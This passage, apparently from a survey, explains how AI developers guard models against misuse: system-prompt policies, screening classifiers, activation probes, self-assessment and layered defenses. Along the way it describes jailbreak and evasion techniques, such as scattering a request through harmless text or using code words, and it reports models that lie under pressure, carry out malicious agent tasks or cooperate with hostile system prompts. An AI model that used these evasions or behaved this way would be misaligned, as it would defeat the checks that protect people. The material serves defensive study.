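However, the card gives no refusal results without the policy, so it doesn't show how many of the refusals the policy caused. Without it, the model might have answered 3% of the requests or 60%. xAI also reports that instructions in the system prompt sharply reduced deception, but it gives the dishonesty rate only with the instructions (43%).

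xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), published a month later, does include one comparison with and without an instruction. It used MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when a prompt puts pressure on it to lie. xAI added a short passage telling the model to answer factual questions truthfully, not to mislead the user and to mention the truth briefly if asked to present something false:

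| Grok 4 Fast | Dishonest answers without the passage | Dishonest answers with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before it answers | 47% | 21% |
| Answering at once | 63% | 54% |

The passage reduced dishonest answers by more than half when the model could reason first, but by only a seventh when it couldn't. As with deliberative alignment, the rule seems to depend on the model's reasoning. Even with reasoning, about one answer in five was dishonest. The card is inconsistent about whether customers got this protection. xAI reports in one part that it had implemented an honesty instruction, but says in another that the deployed prompt had none and recommends that developers add their own.

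Grok 4 Fast also had a meta system prompt. xAI placed this safety prompt before every conversation and appended the operator's prompt to it. Operators could add restrictions, such as a ban on adult content, and xAI trained the model to follow operators' instructions unless they violated the safety policy.

### Moving the policy into training

xAI came to rely more on training in later models. For xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the company trained the model on examples of good responses to harmless and harmful requests, then tested it with the system prompt that customers would get. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), from December, describes the company's most basic safeguard as to "train and instruct" its models to decline. By the time of xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), released in April, xAI was fine-tuning the model on examples of reasoning about the refusal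 policy, much as OpenAI does in deliberative alignment.

| Model | Main way of teaching refusals | Harmful requests answered | With a jailbreak in the system prompt | Malicious agent tasks carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (for operators) | Policy in the system prompt | 0% | 1% | 14% |
| Grok 4 Fast (reasoning) | Policy in the system prompt, plus example refusals in training | 0% | 0% | 8% |
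| Grok 4.1 (reasoning) | Example responses in training | 7% | 2% | 14% |
| Grok 4.20 (single agent) | Training to reason about the policy | 0% | 0% | 30% |

The table's score for Grok 4.1 isn't comparable with the earlier ones, so it isn't evidence that refusals got worse when xAI shifted to training with that model. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI discovered that its earlier cards had scored only the English prompts, although the test set covered six languages. The zeros for Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast therefore don't measure how those models handled requests in Arabic or Chinese. The 7% for Grok 4.1 is the first properly multilingual result, and xAI warns against comparing it with the previous ones. Oddly, Grok 4.1 answered fewer harmful requests when they came with a jailbreak, perhaps because the standard jailbreak templates were so recognizable that they made the model more likely to refuse.

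The last column covers tasks such as fraud and harassment that the model is asked to carry out with tools. Every version did worse on these than in chat. Grok 4.20 refused essentially all the plain harmful requests but carried out nearly a third of the malicious agent tasks. A refusal policy that works in conversation can evidently fail when the model takes actions, whether the policy is in the prompt or the weights.

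Prompt injection also succeeded more often, in 33% of cases against Grok 4.20 compared with 2% against Grok 4. xAI had credited the system prompt with making Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast more robust to these attacks. The Grok 4.20 card doesn't mention such a prompt. The lack of one might explain part of the increase, but the underlying model had changed too.

### When the system prompt is the attack

A model that follows system prompts more faithfully also follows harmful ones more faithfully. xAI tested this in an automated audit, in which one model creates detailed scenarios that put pressure on another. The results below show how often three Grok models cooperated with misuse in agent scenarios, first in the ordinary test and then with a system prompt that encouraged misuse:

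| Model | Ordinary test | With a system prompt that encouraged misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 16% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 24% | 20% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 32% |

The hostile prompt made no difference to Grok 4 but nearly doubled cooperation in Grok 4.20. xAI describes the increase as a side effect of better instruction following. Grok 4.20 had answered 0% of harmful requests with a jailbreak in the system prompt, but that test used single messages and standard templates. The audit's detailed scenarios are closer to what a determined operator could build.

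A basic problem with giving operators more authority than users is that anyone with an account and a payment card can be an operator, so an attacker can often write the system prompt instead of trying to override it. OpenAI and Anthropic address this by ranking their own rules above the operator's, but models still have to be trained to follow those rules. To follow legitimate operators closely and refuse malicious ones, a model has to judge what an instruction is for, and making it more obedient doesn't by itself give it that ability.

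The system prompt has a smaller role in Grok 4.6, from August 2026, than in Grok 4. SpaceXAI attributes refusals to several safeguards, beginning with safety training. The system prompt steers the model toward honesty and draws special attention to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. It is also meant to prevent the model from refusing harmless or hypothetical questions, whereas xAI used Grok 4's prompt mainly to increase refusals. Filters for the most severe harms run only on some products.

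Grok 4.6 complied with 0.93% of harmful requests in a test covering six languages, slightly fewer than Grok 4.5. That figure measures all the safeguards together, and SpaceXAI doesn't report what happens when it removes any one of them. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) announced an "entirely new safeguard stack" in September without mentioning system prompts. In its model cards from Grok 4 to Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI never compares refusal rates with and without the system prompt, though doing so would only require running the same requests twice.

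### Should system prompts be secret?

Companies have some reason to keep their system prompts private. An attacker who can read a rule can look for requests that fall just outside it, and a competitor can copy a prompt that took months to refine. But the prompt is part of the model's input, so the model can repeat it. The model may break an instruction to keep the prompt secret, as it may break any other rule. Operators should therefore assume that users will eventually see their system prompts, and should never put passwords or customer data in them.

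A filter on the output can make a prompt harder to extract. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison relayed a report that a $300-a-month version of Grok 4 said it was unable to show its system prompt when asked. Sometimes it began to print parts of the prompt before another mechanism seemed to cut it off, though Willison acknowledged that this might be a display bug. The model also said yes when the user asked whether it had instructions not to reveal the prompt, but the question was leading and could easily have prompted that answer.

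Publishing a system prompt has clearer benefits than keeping it secret. Users can see what the company has told the model about politics, health or the company itself, and researchers can test the prompt's effect, as *Chunky Post-Training* did with Claude's. Publication should weaken security only slightly if the prompt isn't the only protection against a serious harm. If people can get around a rule just by reading it, the company needs a stronger safeguard against that harm anyway.

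Readers still have to trust that the published text is the one in use. After Grok produced offensive posts in July 2025, xAI blamed prompts that Willison (2025) noted were missing from its public collection. Willison has called for xAI to publish its prompts automatically, which would make such gaps less likely. Even then, outsiders would see only the prompts for xAI's own products. Operators write their own prompts for everything they build on these models, and few publish them.

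## How are incoming prompts screened automatically?

A system prompt works only if the main model follows it. Prompt screening adds a separate check, which can stop a request that the model would have answered. The check may range from a list of forbidden words to a second language model that reads the whole conversation. The more accurate checks used to take a lot of compute to run on every message, and much of the recent work has gone into reducing that compute.

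### Word lists and small classifiers

The simplest check compares the prompt with a list of banned words. It needs almost no computing power, and anyone can see why it blocked a message. But it doesn't account for meaning. If the list contains "ricin", a poison found in castor beans, the check blocks a nurse's question about treating ricin poisoning and misses a poisoner's request that misspells the word.

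A small text classifier takes the whole sentence into account. Its developer labels many examples and trains a model to score each new text for each category of harm. In August 2022, OpenAI offered its customers a free classifier, the moderation endpoint, which scored the text an operator sent it for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. A polite question about making a nerve agent doesn't fit any of these categories well, and OpenAI had to collect more examples and retrain the classifier to add a new category.

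Meta's Llama Guard, released in December 2023, made the categories easier to change. Meta fine-tuned a language model with seven billion parameters to read a list of prohibited categories followed by a conversation, then write "safe" or "unsafe" and name any categories involved. The probability the model assigns to "unsafe" can serve as the score. An operator can edit the list without retraining the model, although it will probably do best on categories similar to the ones Meta used.

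OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, is a pair of open-weight reasoning models that check text against a full written policy. The operator supplies the policy and the text, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before giving a decision and an explanation. A toxicology service and a tutoring company can therefore use the same model with different rules. The reasoning makes it slower and more expensive to run than a small classifier, and OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

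Specialized classifiers have sometimes performed surprisingly badly. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* tested commercial screening products and found that they detected some known jailbreaks but were poor at interpreting what the prompts meant. Some caught almost none of the harmful questions when the researchers asked them directly or disguised them in an unfamiliar way. Asking a general-purpose language model whether the question was harmful worked much better. In the discussion under the paper, one of the researchers added that even Llama Guard 4 did poorly on many direct questions, and that a good classifier should distinguish an elaborate story that asks for a pancake recipe from one that asks how to make a bomb. A classifier that has only learned what jailbreaks look like would flag both.

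In the same tests, Claude 3.7 answered up to 30% of the questions it had correctly identified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. Those models are old now, but a developer might still want a separate check even when the main model is good at recognizing harm. Ordinary software acts on the screening classifier's score, so screening can keep a request from being answered once it has been recognized as harmful.

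### From written rules to a trained classifier

Anthropic writes the rules in plain language and uses them to generate training data. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first version, which they built to protect against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions about a subject, because, like OpenAI, they expected a would-be weapon maker to need many answers.

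The rules are called a constitution, but they are separate from the document that describes Claude's character. They list categories of content that the classifier should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the allowed categories include high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, while the prohibited ones include buying or purifying restricted chemicals. Like contrast examples in fine-tuning, the allowed categories are meant to keep the classifier from blocking everything on the subject.

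A language model trained to be helpful but not to refuse then writes prompts for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model filters out any refusals. The researchers make more examples by translating and rewording these, changing the system prompt and inserting them into known jailbreaks. They also have a model generate new attacks, and they add ordinary harmless conversations collected from contractors. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can edit the rules and generate new data.

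The researchers used this data to fine-tune two language models as classifiers. The input classifier judges the prompt. The output classifier gives a new score after each token of the answer, so the system can stop the answer partway through. Its training loss is

L = λ × (next-token loss) + the sum, over every position t in the answer, of BCE(y, pₜ)

y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and pₜ is the classifier's estimate, after t tokens, of the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −ln pₜ for a harmful answer and −ln(1 − pₜ) for a harmless one. For a harmful answer, BCE is 1.61 if pₜ is 0.2 and 0.11 if pₜ is 0.9. The next-token loss is the ordinary loss from language-model training. It discourages the classifier from fitting its examples too narrowly, and λ sets its weight.

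The system stops an answer if the score passes a chosen threshold. Sharma and colleagues also tried using the highest score so far instead of the latest one, which improved performance. This matches practice, since the system can't reverse a decision to stop an answer.

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to break it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The researchers estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody got the model to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give, though it did reveal some harmful information. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be usable.

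A more practical version, fine-tuned from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, blocked only information about chemical weapons. In an automated test, the guarded model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the unguarded one. The classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised its refusal rate on live requests by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a bug bounty program found one universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, American and British government AI institutes also looked for weaknesses, testing several versions of the classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release.

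### Judging the prompt and the answer together

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two general weaknesses in the older design, in which one classifier saw only the prompt and another saw only the response. Attackers could hide a harmful request from the input classifier by scattering pieces of it through harmless material. They could also hide a harmful answer from the output classifier by having the model use code words. For example, instructions for preparing "food flavorings" look like cooking unless the classifier has also seen that the prompt uses the term for dangerous chemicals.

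These disguises also make the main model less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the questions on a difficult science test correctly. Under two such attacks, its score fell to 49% and 32.3%. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore get a worse answer, but the large difference between the two scores suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

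The researchers replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first scores the prompt alone, then scores the answer together with the prompt, in batches of tokens as the main model writes it. A scattered request often becomes recognizable once the model starts putting the pieces together. The exchange classifier needed no special training, because a classifier trained on prompts also worked well on whole exchanges. But it was a larger model than the old output classifier and had to process every answer, so screening took 50% more compute than before.

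To compare the systems, Anthropic again paid people to attack them. Cunningham and colleagues counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older design and 2 in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier.

### Sending only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier

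Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes a lot of computation. In a cascade, a cheap classifier checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to an expensive classifier, which decides whether to block them. The average cost per exchange is

cost = c₁ + f × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the cheap and expensive classifiers and f is the fraction of exchanges that the first passes to the second. In Anthropic's cascade, the first classifier was about a third of the size of the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second costs 1 unit, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units.

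Since a flag from the first classifier doesn't block anything, the developer can set its threshold low and accept many false positives. The threshold still matters because a harmful exchange that the first classifier doesn't flag never reaches the second. Anthropic set the threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of harmful examples from earlier attack exercises.

The new system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier alone. Only part of this reduction came from the cascade, because the researchers also switched to a newer classifier model and more efficient software. The updated second classifier would have cut compute by a factor of three without a first stage.

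OpenAI also uses two tiers, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that its first tier identifies the topic. In GPT-5's system, a fast classifier determined whether the content was related to biology, and if it was, a second check that used more compute followed. OpenAI's system would therefore probably send the student's question about snake venom to the second tier, however innocent it looked. Anthropic's first tier is meant to detect attempted misuse, so it might let the question through immediately.

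### Reading the model's own activations

In Anthropic's cascade, the first classifier accounted for about 77% of the screening cost, because it had to run on everything. The researchers replaced it with a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's activations instead of the text. The main model has already computed these numbers in order to write its answer. At token t, the probe calculates

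zₜ = w · aₜ + b

pₜ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−zₜ))

- aₜ is the list of activations for that token. Anthropic joined the lists from all the layers of the model into one.
- w is a list of weights, one for each activation, which the probe learns in training.
- w · aₜ means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results.
- b is a constant, which the probe also learns.
- pₜ is the estimated probability of harm, and zₜ is the same estimate expressed as log-odds.

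Suppose there are only two activations, 0.5 and 2.0, with weights of −1 and 1.5, and b is −1. Then zₜ = −0.5 + 3.0 − 1 = 1.5, and the estimated probability of harm is 82%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

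A single odd word can make the score jump, so during training the researchers averaged zₜ over the latest 16 tokens. In use, they keep a running average, which requires storing only one number. They also changed how much each token counts in the training loss. Imagine two answers that begin with the same harmless paragraph, after which one becomes dangerous and the other doesn't. The labels apply to whole answers, so if every token counted equally, the probe would learn to score the shared paragraph at 50%. The researchers instead weighted each token in proportion to

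e^(z̄ₜ ÷ τ)

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score and τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weights differ. A token with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe can then give the opening paragraph a low score with almost no penalty, even if the answer later turns harmful. In a harmless answer, any high score gets a large weight, so training strongly discourages false alarms.

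The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks on Anthropic's systems. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against it, nearly as few as against a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged more harmless science questions than the classifier did. Averaging their scores worked better than using either alone, apparently because they tend to make different mistakes. Recorded attacks can't adapt to a new defense, a limitation Anthropic had also warned about with an earlier method that reused the main model's computation. That method added only about one layer's worth of work and slightly outperformed a separate classifier that required 25% extra computation.

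In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to the Haiku 4.5 classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives 2.0 (a probability of 88%) and the classifier gives −3.0 (5%), the combined score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25 (about 44%). The final threshold determines whether the system blocks the exchange. When Anthropic ran the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of that traffic.

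### What each change achieved

Cunningham and colleagues give the cost of screening relative to the older design, along with refusals and the results of the paid attacks:

| System | Screening compute (older design = 100) | Share of live requests refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Number found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.01871 | 13 in 695,000 |
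| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.00885 | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.00878 | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.00505 | 1 in 198,000 |

The savings are clear, but the vulnerability rates depend on very few cases. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 3.7 vulnerabilities, and chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. Pooling the results for the newer designs gives stronger evidence that they are more secure than the older one. Attackers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts on them, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. The evidence that the final system is more secure than the cascade before it is much weaker.

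Anthropic also changed the tests for the last two systems, raising the maximum reward to $35,000, replacing four of the eight questions and showing participants how it would grade their answers. These changes should have made attacks more effective, so they probably don't explain the improvement. But a bounty program doesn't reach every capable attacker. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-classifier cascade, while experts outside the program found one with automated tools and a lot of effort.

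The first row of the table is for Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old design, not the system that Sharma and colleagues tested in 2025. The table sets the compute used for screening in that version at 100, so the 3.5 in the last row means 3.5% of that amount, not 3.5% of the main model's compute. The 23.7% reported in 2025 was relative to the main model. If the rebuilt classifiers also added about 24%, the final system would add about 0.8%, close to the roughly 1% that Anthropic gives for traffic to Claude Opus 4.

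The refusal rates differ for similar reasons. The 2025 system added 0.38 percentage points to refusals. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their rebuilt version to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, and it refused 0.073% of live traffic. Anthropic's advertised 87% drop in refusals compares the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. Compared with the rebuilt version, the drop is about a third, and the two intermediate systems refused fewer requests than the final one.

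### A probe that keeps track of the conversation

Harm can be harder to judge when a model works as an agent, because one session may contain a hundred commands and only a few of them may be harmful. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe developed for this setting at the AI company Reflection AI. Anthropic's probe scores each token from that token's activations, and only its running average carries information from earlier tokens. The newer probe also updates a compact memory as it goes, so its score reflects earlier messages.

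Alfano and colleagues also labeled the parts of each training session separately. A language model divided each session into chunks, such as one request or one action, and answered a fixed series of questions about how the company's cyber policy applied to each chunk. The probe could then learn that a harmful request followed by a refusal contains one harmful chunk and one harmless one. A single label for the whole conversation would have taught it to flag the refusal too.

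The researchers set the probe's threshold to flag at most 5% of difficult but harmless sessions. It then caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for a separate language model reading the text. Running the probe on one extra chip slowed the main model's output by only 0.6%. The accuracy figures are probably slightly too high, because the test left out chunks that the labeling model rated ambiguous, which would be the hardest for a real classifier to judge. In a replay of recorded attacks, the probe cut the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attackers had no chance to adjust to the probe, and the researchers counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it at any point before the response ended.

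### Having the model assess the conversation afterwards

Anthropic's newest check uses the main model itself. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude reports whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether Claude refused and how urgently a person should review it, with a one-sentence explanation. The user doesn't see this exchange, and it doesn't become part of the later conversation.

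The main model's computations on the conversation are still in memory, so it has to process only the instruction and write a few more tokens, whereas a separate classifier would have to process the whole conversation again. According to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, screening this way adds less than 2% to the computation.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier can also be wrong, so these figures measure agreement between two models and don't show how much of the actual misuse either one caught. A false-positive rate of 1% would be very high for a system that blocks requests, but it is easier to accept when a flag only affects what investigators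 look at. (When misuse is rare, even a low rate can make most flags false.)

To train Claude to do this, Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, write example assessments, and then used reinforcement learning to reward accurate ones. 凤凰网 reports that the method depends heavily on model size. At the same false-positive rate, the smallest of four models caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%. The skill also seems fairly general. When the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, the model was still almost as good at detecting them.

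O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the same model gives the answer and then judges it. If a jailbreak has persuaded Claude that a request is harmless, Claude may repeat the mistake when it assesses the conversation. A separate classifier understands less of the context, but the same jailbreak may not work on it. O'Shei expects companies to keep both kinds of check.

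凤凰网 reports that when Anthropic's researchers used self-assessment to block attacks as they happened, it reduced the attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. A blocked attacker knows at once that an attempt has failed and can keep changing the wording until something works. Anthropic therefore uses the assessments for later review. Each night, the system groups the flags by customer and sends accounts with several serious ones to investigators. This gives attackers no warning and no feedback on new wording, but the model has already answered by the time investigators see the flags.

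Grouping flags can also reveal harm that is visible only across many requests. In Anthropic's example, a request to click a button on a website could be part of a test or of a scheme to defraud advertisers with fake clicks. In one case, self-assessment found that a single business customer had committed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, and Anthropic reported them to NCMEC. Zhang and colleagues also use the findings from self-assessment to improve their other classifiers.

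### What happens after a flag

Anthropic runs several classifiers at once, each for particular kinds of harm, so its response can depend on which classifier flags a prompt and on the confidence score.

The most direct response is blocking, where the system rejects the prompt or stops the answer. This prevents the harm but leaves a legitimate user with nothing. Falling back to a weaker model still gives the user an answer, but that model needs good safeguards of its own. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model.

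A warning suits users who may have made a mistake or may stop when challenged. If the violations continue, the company can tighten the screening for that user alone. Anthropic, for example, may temporarily make its filters more sensitive for people who repeatedly break its rules, then remove the stricter settings after a period with few or no violations. As a result, a borderline prompt can be blocked on one account but allowed on another.

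Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* describes extra filters that operators can add to detect potentially harmful prompts, and suggests that some products limit users to a fixed set of prompts. For example, a shop's chatbot that only answers questions about orders doesn't need to accept open-ended prompts.

Human review gives the best chance of understanding an ambiguous case, but reviewers need a record of what happened, and some business customers have contracts under which Anthropic keeps none of their conversations. In November 2026 the company began a public test of a system for these customers. The system can flag misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026).

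### When the classifier works but the system around it doesn't

A good classifier gives no protection if the software ignores its output or never runs it. When invited participants attacked the Constitutional Classifiers prototype, one report appeared to describe a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues then found that a programming error had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. Cunningham and colleagues now recommend testing the complete system as well as the classifier.

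A much larger failure affected Anthropic's contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use had stopped the filters from blocking harmful biology content in those chats. It also turned off logging, so no flags reached reviewers. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have gained access by getting a job with one of its suppliers.

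The company later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the affected period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate attack exercises, and 62 from other sources. Staff read those 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

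## How much protection do several layers add over one?

Adding a second layer can stop nearly all the harmful requests that get past the first, or almost none of them. This depends mainly on whether the two layers miss the same requests, and developers rarely publish figures on this overlap. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

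### The arithmetic of two layers

Suppose an input classifier misses 10% of harmful requests and the model fails to refuse 10% of them. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one layer doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, then 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of harmful requests get past both layers. A third independent layer with the same miss rate would cut this to 0.1%.

If the misses are correlated, more requests get through. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact rate for two layers that check the same input:

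P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the layers' miss rates, and r is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the layers miss exactly the same requests. When both rates are 10%, the square root is 0.09:

| Correlation between misses (r) | Harmful requests that pass both layers | Improvement over one layer |
|---|---|---|
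| 0 | 1% | 10 times fewer |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 5.3 times fewer |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 3.1 times fewer |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 1.8 times fewer |
| 1 | 10% | None |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between two layers' misses nearly doubles the number of requests that get through both, compared with independence. When the miss rates differ, one layer can be useless at only a modest correlation. If one layer misses 3% of requests and the other misses 19%, the correlation can't exceed about 0.36. At that value, the weaker layer misses everything the stronger one misses, so it adds no protection.

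Some researchers use other formulas. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposed set of defenses for government chatbots, estimates the combined rate as

(rate if independent)^(1 − ρ) × (rate of the worst layer)^ρ

For two layers that each have a 10% bypass rate, this formula gives a combined rate of 3.2% at ρ = 0.5, while the exact formula gives 5.5% at r = 0.5. Here ρ only sets a point between independence and complete overlap, so a measured correlation can't take its place. The bypass rates in *CivicShield* are also estimates from earlier literature.

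### What happens when an attacker tries again

A low miss rate gives less protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

At 5.5% per attempt, it is 99.7%.

This calculation assumes that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. But a 1% miss rate could also mean that one request in a hundred always gets through and the other 99 never do. Resending one of those 99 would then achieve nothing, while someone who found the exception could reuse it and share it. Attackers also learn from failed attempts and change their wording, which can raise their chances above 63%.

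But if a company closes the attacker's account after ten attempts, the chance of a success falls to 9.6%, at least until the attacker opens another account. Closing accounts therefore adds protection without making any individual prompt less likely to get through.

### Why layers miss the same requests

Layers with something in common tend to have the same weaknesses. Two classifiers trained on the same examples will probably both do badly on a type of request missing from those examples. If they also started from the same base model, they may both be poor at reading a rare language. A gap in the written policy can affect both refusal training and classifiers, even though they work quite differently, because both are based on that policy.

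Misses can also overlap when the layers share nothing, because some requests are simply harder to recognize. Suppose 90% of harmful requests are plain, and each layer misses 3% of them. The other 10% are well disguised, and each layer misses 73% of those. Each layer then misses 10% overall. Even if the misses are independent for any given request, the share that passes both layers is

0.9 × 0.03² + 0.1 × 0.73² = 5.4%

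That is almost the same as the result for a correlation of 0.5. Eckhardt and Lee developed this explanation for separately written programs that fail on the same inputs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies it to AI models that write and check software.

The same reasoning shows how two layers can miss fewer requests than they would if their errors were independent. Suppose half of all harmful requests have an innocent-looking prompt, and the other half produce an innocent-looking answer. An input classifier misses 18% of the first half and 2% of the second, while an output classifier misses 2% of the first and 18% of the second. Each misses 10% overall, but only 0.36% of requests pass both, compared with 1% if the errors were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* credits Littlewood and Miller with showing that deliberately different designs can have this effect.

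A developer can therefore get more protection from a new layer by giving it different information, such as the account's history, or by making it work differently, for example with fixed rules. But layers that seem different may still miss the same requests, so the developer has to measure how often they do.

### Two language models or one model and a list of rules

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured overlap in checks on AI agents, which approve or block an action before the agent carries it out. The test had 1,119 labeled actions, including 560 that the checks ought to block. One check was a set of 174 text patterns that needed no AI model. The others were general-purpose language models acting as judges. These are results for two typical pairs:

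| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Expected for both if independent | Actually missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Text patterns and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

By the formula above, the correlation between the two language models' misses is about 0.43. Yang also converts each result into an equivalent number of independent layers:

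n = ln(rate at which all miss) ÷ ln(geometric mean of the separate miss rates)

The value of n is about 1.3 (ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105) for the two language models and about 2.1 for the text patterns and the language model together.

Using models from different companies helped little. A pair from OpenAI and DeepSeek was worth 1.3 to 1.4 layers, depending on whether referring an action to a human counts as catching it. Adding more language models also had limited value. Yang added either the fourth model or the text patterns to each possible group of three models. Across the four groups, the patterns caught 86 actions that the three models had missed, and the fourth model caught 22. If a referral counts as a catch, the patterns caught 31 and the fourth model 21, so the advantage of the patterns depends partly on whether someone reviews the referrals.

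The study also shows that testing a layer alone can overstate how much protection it adds to the other layers. Adding patterns for cloud services cut the rule set's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new patterns caught nothing that the groups of three language models had let through.

Text patterns aren't a general solution, however. They missed about 6% of the actions in two collections that the project had used to tune or patch the rules, and 53% in a third collection from areas the rules didn't cover. On another team's collection of risky commands, where every check missed most cases, the misses of patterns and a model were only about midway between fully overlapping and independent. Nobody in the study adapted their actions to get past the checks, but an attacker who knew the patterns could avoid them.

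### When a good combination makes a poor system

Low overlap between layers' errors helps only if the software lets each layer act. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared a lightweight classifier based on word frequencies with a small neural network called Mamba. On familiar kinds of prompts, only 23% of their errors (missed attacks and false alarms) overlapped, which suggested that the two types would work well together.

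The researchers then built GuardChain, which runs a list of text patterns, a similar lightweight classifier and Mamba in sequence. Each stage can block a prompt, allow it or pass it on. The lightweight classifier passes a prompt to Mamba only if it estimates the probability of an attack at between 35% and 65%.

The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

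| System | Prompts from familiar sources | Prompts from new sources |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap classifier alone | 0.968 | 0.412 |
| Mamba alone | 0.960 | 0.981 |
| GuardChain with all three stages | 0.911 | 0.573 |

GuardChain did worse than its best component on both sets. On familiar prompts, the loss came mainly from adding the text patterns, which decided 18% of cases before either classifier ran. On new sources, the lightweight classifier labeled 72% of the attacks harmless with such confidence that GuardChain never passed them to Mamba. Mamba would have caught most of these attacks, but it also flagged roughly 40 of the 100 harmless prompts. Because 97% of the prompts from new sources were attacks, a system that blocked everything would have scored 0.985, slightly above Mamba's 0.981.

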